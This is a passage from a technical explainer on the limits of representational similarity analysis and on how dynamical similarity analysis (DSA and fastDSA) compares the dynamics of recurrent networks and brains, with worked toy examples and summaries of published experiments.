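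A squared distance is a sum over units, so a random sample of units can estimate it up to scale. This makes the result for random neurons less worrying than it sounds. Without this property, RSA would be useless for brain recordings, because researchers can record only a small fraction of a region's neurons.

The neurons that contributed most to the main direction of variation in the responses are more of a problem, because they gave high scores but all came from a small part of the encoding manifold. In the retina, such a sample leaves out most of the cell types. A model could therefore match the RDM of a whole population while reproducing only a few of its types of neuron. But the 5% of neurons that contributed least to the main direction scored much lower, so not every small group can match the whole population.

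Clumping the sampled neurons also made little difference. Bertram and colleagues drew about 100 neurons, either spread evenly over the encoding manifold or bunched into ten tight groups. In the retina, the RSA score against the full population was 0.89 for the spread-out sample and 0.95 for the bunched one. Only the similarity of the encoding manifolds was consistently higher for the spread-out sample.

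### Should a similarity measure ignore the units?

A defender of RSA could reply that it is meant to ignore all this, because a rotation can turn a population of specialized units into one where every unit responds to a bit of everything, without changing any distance. Bertram and colleagues concede in an appendix that earlier work established this, and that nobody designed RSA or CKA to show that two networks share the same circuits. They present the controlled experiment and the new measure as their contribution.

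The reply is right when the claim is about decodable information, because a linear readout can undo the rotation. But if someone uses RSA to make a claim about mechanism, a high score between an ordinary and a clustered network is a false match, even though RSA was never meant to detect the difference.

A matching encoding manifold would not establish a shared mechanism either, because two units can respond alike and send their output to different places. Bertram and colleagues do not claim that the manifold identifies causal circuits, and they have not yet tested the Gromov–Wasserstein measure against known circuit differences between a model and a brain. Their clustering loss also changed how sharply each unit was tuned and how the units were connected, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes caused the differences in blur and attribution.

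### Easy features dominate the geometry

An RDM can also reflect some of a single network's computations more than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard feature was whether four other digits included an odd number of ones. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for lists they had never seen.

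The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, where both features are used in the same way, each determining one answer through one linear readout. In the version that *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%.

A tenfold difference in variance has an even larger effect on RSA. Suppose a feature has two equally common values, is coded along its own direction and accounts for variance *v*. It adds 4*v* to the squared distance between two stimuli that differ on it, and nothing if they agree. Let **E** be the RDM of a system that codes only the easy feature, with 1 for pairs that differ on it and 0 for pairs that agree, and let **H** be the same for the hard feature. Ignoring the rest of the variance, the network's RDM is proportional to 10**E**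 + **H**. In a large set of stimuli where the two features vary independently, this RDM has a Pearson correlation of 10/√101, or 0.995, with **E**, but only 1/√101, or about 0.10, with **H**. RSA therefore makes the network look almost identical to one that computes only the easy feature.

Trained networks behave roughly this way. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, first reported that networks trained on both easy and hard features most resembled networks trained only on the easy ones. The later experiments found the same, and networks trained only on the hard feature were not especially similar even to one another. In some cases, networks that computed the same hard features matched each other less well than they matched networks that computed easy features from the same inputs, so the comparisons produced both false matches and missed matches.

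Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes, one of which is learning order. Networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner account for more of the variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the difference in variance shrank but did not disappear.

The other reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "at least one, but not both", or by checking separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Both methods give the same answer, but their intermediate steps arrange the inputs differently. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of the inputs that feature depends on, the gap disappeared.

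These different ways of computing a feature also affect the noise ceiling, which is set so that a model need not explain any disagreement between participants. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two brains might disagree because they compute the same thing in incompatible formats. A model could then reach the ceiling without performing that computation at all. In their simulations, the networks with easy features could not do the hard tasks, but they would have passed such a test against the networks with hard features.

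"Bias" may not be the right word for this, because the easy feature really does take up more of the network's activity. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of these networks to predict a label that both features predicted well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A smaller push to the network's activity was also enough to flip its answer about the hard feature than its answer about the easy one. The variance therefore indicates how easily later learning can pick up a feature and how large a disturbance the feature can withstand, but not whether the network uses it. The researchers confirmed that these networks used both features by pushing the activity along one feature's direction, which could change the answer for that feature without changing the other.

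The direction of the effect varies, so a researcher cannot simply correct for it. In one set of image experiments, networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. Nobody knows whether brains have a similar bias. If they do, a model could explain most of the variance in a brain region and still miss the most complex part of what the region computes.

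In the most extreme case, the geometry of a system's states reveals almost nothing about what the system computes. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted result that is designed to be unreadable. A system can therefore compute with information that no simple readout could recover. But the technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may be a reason to expect brains and trained networks to use more readable formats.

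### A ring code that changes its distances but not its job

Networks can also have different geometries just because of where their neurons are centred. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) demonstrate this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, using a code small enough to check by hand.

The stimulus is a direction on a circle, such as an object's direction of motion. Four neurons have preferred directions at *φ*, *φ* + 90°, *φ* + 180° and *φ* + 270°. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The offset *φ* is arbitrary because the circle has no natural starting point.

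Let *φ* be between 0° and 90°, and present stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The first two response patterns are

0°: (cos *φ*, 0, 0, sin *φ*)

90°: (sin *φ*, cos *φ*, 0, 0)

Only the first neuron responds to both, so the inner product of the patterns is sin *φ* cos *φ*. The same is true of every pair of neighbouring stimuli. Opposite stimuli activate no neuron in common, and their inner product is 0. Every pattern has a length of 1, so the squared distance between two patterns is 2 minus twice their inner product:

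| Offset *φ* | Inner product of neighbours | Squared distance, neighbours | Squared distance, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 15° | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

At 0°, all four stimuli are equally far apart. At 45°, neighbours are much closer together than opposites, as on the circle itself.

Yet a linear readout can recover the stimulus exactly at every offset. For any stimulus, at most two neurons are active, and their preferred directions are at right angles. Their responses are the components of the stimulus along those two directions. The readout recovers the stimulus by multiplying each neuron's preferred direction by its response and adding the results.

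Whether RSA detects the change in geometry depends on how it compares the RDMs. With these four stimuli, every offset strictly between 0° and 90° gives an RDM with one value for the four neighbouring pairs and a larger value for the two opposite pairs. Any two such RDMs have a Pearson correlation of 1 and the same rank order. At 0°, all the distances are equal, so the correlation is undefined. Linear CKA also depends on the ratios of the distances, and it falls to 0.82 when the representation at 0° is compared with the one at 45°.

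A correlation can detect the change if there are more stimuli. With eight stimuli spaced 45° apart, the squared-distance RDMs for offsets of 0° and 45° have a Pearson correlation of 0.66. The two codes differ in which stimuli 90° apart are close together. At an offset of 0°, the stimuli at 45° and 135° are closer than those at 0° and 90°, and at an offset of 45° the order is reversed. The perfect correlation with four stimuli therefore came from using so few, and the lower score with eight describes the geometry more accurately.

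The lower score is a missed match if the claim is about the circle as a whole. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that, when all directions are equally common, changing the offset doesn't affect average performance in any task that treats all directions alike. This remains true when the responses are noisy, as long as the noise depends on the stimulus and the offset only through the response.

But the offset does matter for telling 0° from 90°. With independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every neuron, the best possible accuracy is about 76% when *φ* is 0° and 69% when it is 45°. The RDM correctly reflects this difference. The 45° offset also makes other pairs of directions easier to tell apart, and these gains balance the loss, so the two codes are equally good overall but differ in which directions they separate best.

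The example generalises. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that shifting the stimuli leaves all the inner products unchanged only if the shift acts on the response patterns as a rotation or reflection. Many nonlinear codes do not meet this condition. In the ring code, moving the stimulus past a certain point silences one neuron and activates another. No single rotation of the response space can reproduce this change for all stimuli.

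How much this matters depends on how densely the neurons cover the circle. When the number of neurons *n* is a multiple of four and each neuron responds to half the circle, the normalised inner product of stimuli 90° apart varies with the offset by at most (2/*n*) tan(*π*/*n*). This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.004 for 40. A large population with broad tuning is therefore little affected, but the variation returns if each neuron responds to only a narrow range of directions.

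Training can also leave a large network with few effective neurons. In some of the simulations, all 15 neurons in a network became aligned along four directions. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. The offset drifted as training continued, and the inner products drifted with it, so a change in a brain region's RDM over days or weeks would not by itself show that the region's function had changed.

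The researchers also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce pictures of one handwritten Japanese character at 180 rotations. The more two networks differed in their offsets, the lower the CKA between them (*r* = −0.91), but a network's offset had no clear relation to how well it reproduced the pictures (*r* = 0.03). A measure that ignored the offset would avoid this problem, but designing one generally requires knowing the symmetry of the stimuli in advance, which is hard for natural images.

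Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, describes a simpler way for an RDM to change without much effect on function. Once two stimuli are far enough apart, moving them further apart hardly makes them easier to distinguish. With noise of variance 1, a distance of 6 already allows 99.9% accuracy. Increasing the distance to 10 barely improves accuracy but nearly triples the squared distance. Lin therefore sets all distances below a lower threshold to zero and all those above an upper threshold to the same maximum. In Lin's tests, this identified brain regions and network layers about as well as ordinary RSA. This method would not solve the problem with the ring code, where the distances that change can be small enough to matter.

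### One function, almost any geometry

The ring code has only one adjustable number. In a deep linear network, far more can change without affecting the output. Such a network multiplies its input **x** by one table of weights to get the hidden responses, then multiplies those by a second table to get the output:

**h** = **W**₁**x**, **y** = **W**₂**h**

Replacing **W**₁ with **QW**₁ and **W**₂ with **W**₂**Q**⁻¹, where **Q** is any invertible matrix, leaves the output the same for every input because the two changes cancel. But the hidden responses become **Qh**, so the inner product of two of them changes from **h**ᵀ**h**′ to **h**ᵀ**Q**ᵀ**Qh**′.

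Suppose the hidden responses are those of System X from the earlier examples: (0, 0) for the dog, (1, 0) for the cat, (4, 0) for the car and (4, 2) for the truck. If we multiply the second unit's activity by 5 and divide its outgoing weights by 5, the output does not change. The truck's response is now (4, 10), and the squared distance from car to truck rises from 4 to 100. The old and new RDMs have a Pearson correlation of 0.40, even though the two networks compute the same function.

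In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe worked out every solution of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. Many of these solutions allow almost any geometry. They built one network whose hidden responses to a set of items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. They also made the hidden responses of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits form a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave every training image the same label as before.

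Conversely, if only **W**₂ changes, the network computes a different function but its hidden layer keeps exactly the same RDM. Two networks can therefore match perfectly in one layer and still give different outputs, because the weights after that layer may differ.

However, the RDM is fixed if the network has the smallest possible weights for its task, because its hidden responses are then determined up to a rotation or reflection. The same is true if the network minimises the combined size of its hidden responses and output weights. In this second case, the geometry reflects the structure of the task. For example, when the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden responses.

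Braun and colleagues simulated networks that move at random among solutions to the same task. RSA scores between two networks varied unpredictably among the unconstrained solutions, whether or not the networks computed the same function, but stayed constant among solutions with a fixed geometry. The two kinds of fixed geometry generally differ, however, so two networks can both compute the same function efficiently and still not match perfectly.

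Braun and colleagues mathematically tested three possible reasons why separately trained networks, or brains, would have similar geometries: accuracy on new data, resistance to noise in the inputs, and resistance to noise in the weights. Only the last determines the geometry. Large hidden responses or large output weights would amplify noise in the weights, so the least sensitive solutions keep both small, and their geometry reflects the task.

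Synapses are noisy, so a need for robustness to that noise could be part of why brains and models match. This is plausible, but the proof covers only linear networks, and the supporting simulations used small nonlinear ones. If it is right, a match between a brain and a model reflects a shared need for robustness as well as a shared task. A low score is weak evidence that two systems compute different functions unless there is reason to think both need to be robust.

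### Changes that preserve the function, the RDM or both

The table lists changes to a hidden layer, with the next layer's weights adjusted to compensate where possible. "Same RDM" means the RDM is unchanged except for an overall scale factor.

| Change | Same function? | Same RDM? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the positions of units | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate the responses of a linear layer | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply every unit's activity by the same positive number | Yes | Yes |
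| Multiply one unit's activity by a positive number | Yes | Generally no |
| Duplicate one unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | Yes | Generally no |
| Add an active unit that sends no output | Yes | Generally no |
| Shift the offset of the ring code | Yes, for tasks that treat all directions alike | Generally no |
| Change only the next layer's weights | Generally no | Yes |
| Change incoming weights in directions that the tested stimuli never use | Yes for those stimuli, but not always for others | Yes for those stimuli |

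In a linear network, every invertible **Q** preserves the function. If the responses vary in every direction of the hidden space, **Q** preserves the RDM only when **Q**ᵀ**Q** is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that **Q** is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform stretch. With 100 hidden units, **Q** has 10,000 degrees of freedom, and changes that preserve the RDM account for 4,951 of them. The other 5,049, just over half, change the RDM without affecting the output.

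The overlap is usually much smaller in networks whose units cannot have negative activity, because rotating their responses would generally make some of them negative. Swapping units or rescaling them all equally still preserves both the function and the RDM.

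## Computing DSA, from time series to a distance

In a recurrent network, units feed their activity back to one another, so the activity keeps changing after a stimulus arrives. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) developed DSA in *Beyond Geometry* because comparing the geometry of such networks' states can miss a real match or produce a false one. It can miss a match when two networks have the same kind of attractor but trace out different shapes, perhaps because the recordings sampled different states. It can produce a false match when two networks follow the same average path for different reasons. For example, one network's connections may carry its activity along the path, while the other network's connections pull its activity back towards rest and a strong input pushes it forward.

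*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) notes that RSA can reveal some differences in dynamics if the analyst compares whole trajectories, aligned moment by moment. Even then, RSA compares the states that a system passed through, not the rule that produced them.

### Recording and stacking

The analyst records both systems at evenly spaced moments, usually over many trials. The systems may differ in their numbers of units, trials and time steps. Single trials are more useful than averages because they preserve noise, and a little noise reveals more of a system's rule. If a network always follows the same path, the recording shows its rule only along that path. When noise pushes the network off that path, the recording also shows whether it returns, drifts further away or stays where it is.

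The recorded activity at one moment may not be enough to predict the next. Suppose a network's state moves round a circle, a quarter turn per step, and the analyst records only one of its two units. The readings are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, and so on. A reading of 0 sometimes leads to −1 and sometimes to 1, so no rule based on the current reading can work. Adding the previous reading solves the problem:

| Current reading | Previous reading | Next reading |
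|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next reading is always minus the previous one. If (*a*, *b*) is the pair of current and previous readings, it becomes (−*b*, *a*) at the next step, which is a quarter turn. Pairing the readings therefore recovers the circle, even though the analyst recorded only one unit.

Stacking present and past measurements in this way is called delay embedding. In 1981 Floris Takens proved that, for almost any measurement of a noiseless system, stacking enough delayed copies gives a smooth, reversible relabelling of the system's states. Real recordings are noisy and finite, so the theorem justifies the approach but doesn't guarantee that it will work on them.

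With *n* units and *p* copies, including the current one, each stack contains *np* numbers, and a trial with *T* time steps gives *T* − *p* + 1 stacks. These stacks are the rows of a Hankel matrix. The analyst stacks each trial separately so that no row combines the end of one trial with the start of another. In one analysis, Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delays of 10 variables, which makes 750 columns.

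### Why a linear rule can describe a nonlinear system

DSA describes each system by a linear rule, which multiplies the current state by a fixed matrix to get the next one. This looks too simple for brains and trained networks, which are nonlinear. The justification comes from the Koopman operator, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman introduced in 1931. It acts on measurements of the state, such as one unit's activity or the square of that activity, and not on the state itself. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, define it as

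(𝒦*u*)(*x*) = *u*(*f*(*x*))

where *f* takes each state *x* to the next state and *u* is a measurement. The operator turns a measurement into a forecast of the value it will have one step later. However complicated *f* is, the operator is linear, because the forecast for the sum of two measurements is the sum of their forecasts.

A small example shows how this helps. Let a system have two variables that change at each step as follows:

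*x* → 0.9*x*

*y* → 0.5*y* + *x*²

No 2 × 2 matrix can express this rule, because of the square. But suppose we treat *w* = *x*² as a third measurement. When *x* shrinks to 0.9 of its value, *w* shrinks to 0.81 of its value, so the rule becomes

*x* → 0.9*x*

*y* → 0.5*y* + *w*

*w* → 0.81*w*

This is linear and exact for every state. In most systems, however, each new measurement requires others to predict it, so a complete list would be infinite. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) therefore works with a finite list. It uses least squares to find the matrix that best predicts the measurements at each moment from those at the moment before.

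The analyst still has to choose the measurements, and delayed copies avoid having to guess which functions of the state matter. If we record only *y* in the example, we can work out *w* from its past. The previous value of *w* was *y*ₜ − 0.5*y*ₜ₋₁, and its current value is 0.81 times that. Substituting this into the rule for *y* gives

*y*ₜ₊₁ = 1.31*y*ₜ − 0.405*y*ₜ₋₁

The delayed copy replaces the square, and the rule is still exact. Researchers call this combination of delays and DMD the Hankel alternative view of Koopman, or HAVOK. Ostrow and colleagues chose it for DSA but note that other ways of finding a linear description could replace it.

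### Reducing the table and fitting the rule

Neighbouring delayed copies are often nearly identical, so 750 columns may contain far fewer than 750 independent signals. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the stacks vary and orders them by how much variation each accounts for. The analyst keeps the first *r* directions and describes each stack by its *r* coordinates, **v**. Least squares then gives the *r* × *r* matrix **A** for which

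**v**ₜ₊₁ ≈ **Av**ₜ

comes closest to holding over the whole recording. The two systems need the same *r*, called the rank, so that their matrices are the same size.

DSA rescales the SVD coordinates so that every direction has the same variance. This step, called whitening, can change the distance a great deal. *Tutorial 5*, a programming lesson on DSA by Ostrow and Murphy, simulates two noisy systems that both turn by 0.1 radians per step, one along a circle and the other along an oval. The DSA distance between them is about 0.001. Without whitening it would be about 0.21, because no rotation turns an oval into a circle.

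Whitening also makes easy features less dominant in DSA than they are in RSA. After whitening, a direction with 5% of the variance has the same scale as one with 50%, provided it is among the *r* directions the analyst keeps. The drawback is that whitening also scales up directions that contain mostly noise.

### Why the rotation appears on both sides

The entries of a fitted matrix depend on the choice of axes. Suppose Network P has two units, one that keeps 90% of its activity at each step and one that keeps 50%. In Network Q, each unit keeps 70% of its own activity and receives 20% of the other's:

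**A**_P = [0.9, 0; 0, 0.5]

**A**_Q = [0.7, 0.2; 0.2, 0.7]

Semicolons separate the rows. In Q, the sum of the two activities shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, and the difference between them shrinks to 0.5 of its value. If we turn Q's axes by 45°, so that they measure the sum and the difference, its rule becomes the same as P's.

To see how a rule changes when the axes turn, let **C** be the matrix that converts old coordinates **x** into new ones, **y** = **Cx**. Then

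**y**ₜ₊₁ = **Cx**ₜ₊₁ = **CAx**ₜ = **CAC**⁻¹**y**ₜ

so the rule in the new coordinates is **CAC**⁻¹. Reading from the right, **C**⁻¹ converts the state back to the old axes, **A** moves it forward one step, and **C** returns it to the new axes.

Using **C** only on the left would produce a different system. Suppose an arrow at every point in the marble's bowl shows which way the marble will roll, so that all the arrows point towards the bottom. If we turn each arrow by 180° without moving it, they all point away from the bottom, as they would on a hill. If we also rotate the arrows' positions by 180° around the bottom, they point towards it again. Ordinary Procrustes distance uses **C** only once because it aligns points, which have positions but no arrows.

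The DSA distance is what remains after the best alignment:

*d*(**A**₁, **A**₂) = min over **C** of ‖**A**₁ − **CA**₂**C**⁻¹‖

Here **C** can be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, a reflection, or a combination of the two. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance between networks P and Q is 0.

Now let Network R have the matrix diag(0.9, 0.8), with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If we turn R by an angle *θ* and compare it with P, the difference between the matrices is

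√(0.09 + 0.08 sin²*θ*)

The difference is smallest when *θ* is 0, so the DSA distance is 0.3. A quarter turn would pair P's 0.9 with R's 0.8 and P's 0.5 with R's 0.9, and the difference would be 0.41.

Ostrow and colleagues prove that this distance is a metric. It is the same in both directions, it is zero only when some **C** makes the matrices identical, and going from one system to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Researchers can therefore use the distances in standard methods for grouping and classifying systems.

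### Eigenvalues as decay rates

The numbers 0.9 and 0.5 in Network P are eigenvalues. Each is the factor by which activity along a particular direction changes at every step. An eigenvalue between 0 and 1 is a decay rate:

| Eigenvalue | Steps until half remains | Share left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |

Networks P and R therefore have the same slow decay but differ in how fast their other signal fades. An eigenvalue of 1 means activity persists indefinitely, as in the Holder, and one above 1 means it grows. Oscillations correspond to pairs of complex eigenvalues, whose size gives the rate of decay and whose angle gives how far the activity rotates at each step.

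Two networks can have a small DSA distance even if activity lasts much longer in one than in the other, because the distance is not proportional to differences in duration. Raising an eigenvalue from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the half-life from about 7 steps to 69, but adds only 0.09 to the distance if nothing else changes. Raising one from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3, although it lengthens the half-life by only about two steps.

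The DSA distance between two normal matrices depends only on their eigenvalues. A matrix is normal if **AA**ᵀ = **A**ᵀ**A**, which implies that its eigenvectors, the directions that go with its eigenvalues, are at right angles. Ostrow and colleagues prove that DSA is then equivalent to pairing the eigenvalues of one matrix with those of the other to minimize the sum of squared differences. The distance is the square root of that sum. Apart from a constant factor, this is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of eigenvalues.

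The proof is short when the eigenvalues are real. An orthogonal **C** does not change the norm of either matrix, so the best **C** is the one that makes the inner product of **A**₁ and **CA**₂**C**⁻¹ as large as possible. That inner product is

Σ *p*²ᵢⱼ *λ*ᵢ *μ*ⱼ

where *λ*ᵢ and *μ*ⱼ are the eigenvalues of the two matrices and *p*ᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between their eigenvectors *i* and *j* after alignment. The squared cosines in each row and each column add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average over all possible ways of pairing the eigenvalues. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the best **C** lines up each eigenvector of one matrix with a single eigenvector of the other.

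Matrices that are not normal can have the same eigenvalues and still be far apart. Suppose we add a connection to Network P so that the second unit drives the first:

**A** = [0.9, 1; 0, 0.5]

The eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.5, but the distance from P is 0.85. If the second unit starts at 1 and the first at 0, the first unit's activity rises to 1, 1.4 and then 1.51 before it fades. This temporary rise is called a transient. In P, the first unit's activity would stay at 0.

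The software package *DSA* lets users ignore transients and compare only the eigenvalues. Ostrow, Eisen and Kozachkov, who wrote it, suggest this option for researchers who care only about topological conjugacy, since conjugate systems share their Koopman eigenvalues. Godara and colleagues argue that the orthogonal alignment used in standard DSA is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

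### The angular form

Ostrow and colleagues usually report the distance as an angle:

*d*(**A**₁, **A**₂) = min over **C** of arccos [**A**₁·(**CA**₂**C**⁻¹) / (‖**A**₁‖ ‖**A**₂‖)]

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The same **C** minimises both the angle and the ordinary distance, because each depends on **C** only through this inner product. For Networks P and R, the angle is 0.22 radians.

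The angle ranges from 0 to π. It is 0 if alignment can make one matrix a positive multiple of the other, and π/2 if the inner product is 0 even at the best alignment. It reaches π for rules such as "multiply by 0.9" and "multiply by −0.9", where the first system's state keeps its sign and the second's changes sign at every step.

The angle doesn't depend on the overall size of the matrices, so it can fail to reflect differences in decay. The Holder multiplies its activity by 1 and the Leaker by 0.5. The ordinary distance between their matrices is 0.5, but the angle is 0. The code in Ostrow and Murphy's tutorial scales both matrices to the same norm before aligning them, so it would give 0 with either formula.

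Adding delays can restore the difference. Suppose noise continually perturbs both memories, and the analyst adds one delayed copy and whitens the result. In a long recording, the two fitted matrices have almost the same norm, but the leak changes how their entries are arranged, so the angle between them is about 0.72.

The tutorial has a similar case, which compares the circle and the oval with a random walk that keeps 90% of its position at each step and adds noise. With no extra delays, the walk's distance from each of the other two is about 0.10, which comes from the 0.1 radians that they turn per step. The walk's 10% loss adds nothing to the distance, even though its past position soon stops affecting it while the circle and the oval keep cycling indefinitely.

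The tutorial's result also shows why a small angle is hard to interpret alone. The angle of 0.10 separates a steady oscillation from no oscillation, even though the scale ends at 3.14. Sampling twice as often would have reduced the circle's turn to 0.05 radians per step and halved its distance from the walk.

### Finding the best alignment

No formula gives the best **C** for matrices in general, so DSA searches for it with gradient descent, which repeatedly changes **C** a little in the direction that reduces the distance fastest. But most small changes would stop **C** from being orthogonal.

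DSA avoids this by adjusting a different matrix, **S**, which is skew-symmetric: each entry above the diagonal is minus its mirror image below it. The Cayley transform then converts **S** into a rotation:

**C** = (**I** − **S**)(**I** + **S**)⁻¹

where **I** is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, **S** contains a single free number *s*, and **C** is a rotation by 2 arctan *s*. An *s* of 0 leaves everything in place, and an *s* of 1 gives a quarter turn. The computer can therefore change *s* freely, and **C** will always be a rotation.

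Reflections need a separate search because no gradual change turns a rotation into a reflection. For example, a clockwise and an anticlockwise oscillation match when one is reflected, but not under any rotation in the plane. The software swaps two axes of one system, which reflects it, and searches the rotations again. It keeps the better of the two results.

The problem is also non-convex, so the search can get stuck at an alignment that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. This can only make the distance too large, since the true distance is the minimum over all alignments, so a surprisingly large distance is worth checking by searching again from a different starting point. Ostrow and colleagues recommend experimenting with the search settings for this reason.

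In *Beyond Geometry*'s experiments, the distance levelled off after about 200 steps of Adam, a common version of gradient descent. One comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a V100, a graphics processor for scientific computing. The analyst fits each system only once but has to align every pair, so 240 systems require 28,680 alignments. Running these one after another, at 30 seconds each, would take about ten days.

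### fastDSA

A faster version, fastDSA, appeared in November 2025. It keeps the delay embedding, the linear rule and the distance, but changes how the software chooses the rank and searches for **C**.

fastDSA chooses the rank using a result from random matrix theory that predicts how large the singular values of pure noise are. It keeps only the directions whose singular values exceed a threshold based on this prediction. If the two systems have different ranks, it uses the larger, because in the developers' tests, discarding real signal did more harm than keeping a little noise.

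For the search, the developers tried three alternatives to the Cayley transform:

- **Penalty:** **C** may stop being orthogonal during the search, but the software adds a penalty for this and replaces **C** with a nearby orthogonal matrix at the end.
- **Riemannian:** each step follows the curved surface formed by the orthogonal matrices, and the software puts **C** back on that surface after every step.
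- **Landing:** **C** may drift slightly off the surface, but every step includes a pull back towards it.

The developers tested the searches on pairs of matrices with between 2 and 256 rows. One matrix in each pair was a rotated copy of the other, so the correct distance was always 0. The Landing search found a distance below 0.001 more often than the original DSA search at all sizes, and its error shrank as the matrices grew. The penalty and Riemannian searches became less accurate on larger matrices. The Riemannian search also became slower than DSA for large matrices, so they recommend Landing in most cases.

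In simulations of ring attractors, all three versions gave much the same distances as DSA and ran about 15 times faster. The developers also report a 150-fold speedup for one of these simulations, so the exact gain is unclear. The new searches often needed more steps, for example 117 instead of 84, but each step was much faster. A 15-fold speedup would cut the ten days for 240 systems to about 16 hours.

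The developers also report that fastDSA is more sensitive than a quick method that compares only eigenvalues. fastDSA separated two simulated nonlinear systems that had the same eigenvalues at their resting point but different eigenvectors, while the eigenvalue method struggled. They attribute this to the eigenvectors, which is doubtful because the two systems differ near the resting point by a 45° turn, as Networks P and Q do, and the alignment should remove that difference. The systems' different nonlinear terms are a more likely reason that fastDSA could tell them apart.

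## Tests of DSA on networks whose dynamics are known

The best check on DSA is to apply it to systems whose dynamics researchers know from another source, such as the equations or a direct search for attractors. Ostrow and colleagues ran four experiments on artificial systems, and in three of them they knew the dynamics in this way. They compared most of the results with Procrustes distance, which measures geometry.

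### Same attractors, different geometry

The first experiment tests whether DSA misses matches. It uses the three-bit flip-flop task, in which a network receives occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three input channels and must keep outputting the value of the latest pulse on each. With two possible values per channel, there are eight combinations to remember.

In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied the fixed points, or resting states, of many networks that had learned this task. Whatever their architecture, the networks had a stable fixed point for each of the eight combinations, and these points were arranged like the corners of a cube. But the geometry of the networks' activity varied with architecture.

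Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks, each with 50 units, on the task. They varied the architecture (four types), the function that turns a unit's input into its activity, the learning rate and the random starting weights. They ran every network on the same 64 input sequences, reduced its activity to the ten directions of greatest variance, and applied DSA with 75 delays and a rank of 100.

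Under Procrustes distance, the networks clustered by architecture, and a linear classifier identified a network's architecture from the distances with high accuracy. Under DSA, the architectures mixed together, the distances were close to zero, and the classifier did little better than chance. This supports the claim that DSA can ignore geometry unrelated to the attractors, but a measure that gave almost zero for every pair of systems would also have passed this test.

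Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, used DSA to compare networks that perform the same task with different dynamics. They trained a standard network on the flip-flop task, then trained two more with a penalty that increased with how well their activity linearly predicted that of the earlier networks. A search for fixed points found no stable one in the first alternative network for any of the eight combinations. The second had fixed points at the corners of the cube, but its activity moved away from them. Both networks relied on oscillations, and their outputs were slightly less accurate. DSA placed them well apart from the standard networks, so the DSA distance does increase when the cube of attractors is missing.

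DSA also separated networks by their dynamics in a task where the network has to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. The standard networks all used line attractors and the alternatives used oscillations, and the DSA distances between the two groups were far larger than those among the standard networks. DSA partly grouped the standard networks by the scale of their starting weights, so it picks up more than the type of attractor.

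The penalty also made the alternative networks differ from the standard ones in geometry. To show that DSA detects something that geometric comparisons miss, researchers need systems with the same geometry but different dynamics.

### Same average path, different dynamics

Aniruddh Galgali and colleagues built such systems in 2023, and Ostrow and colleagues used them for their second experiment. The three systems correspond to three ways of making a decision from weak evidence:

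- **Bistable system:** the state starts between two point attractors and falls towards one of them.
- **Line attractor:** the state moves along the line as evidence arrives and stays where the evidence leaves it.
- **Point attractor:** evidence pushes the state away from a single resting point, but the state keeps leaking back.

The researchers knew the dynamics exactly because they had the equations. In the bistable system, for example, the first variable, *x*, changes at the rate *ax*³ + *bx*, plus input and noise, where *a* is negative and *b* is positive. The *bx* term pushes *x* away from zero, and the *ax*³ term pulls it back when it gets further out. With *a* = −4 and *b* = 5.5, *x* settles near 1.17 or −1.17.

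Ostrow and colleagues then calculated inputs that made the line attractor and the point attractor follow the same average path as the bistable system. The same can be done for the Holder and the Leaker, the two toy memories from earlier. Suppose both start at 0 and should reach 1, 2 and 3 on average over the next three steps. The Holder needs an input of 1 at each step. The Leaker loses half its activity at each step, so it needs inputs of 1, 1.5 and 2.

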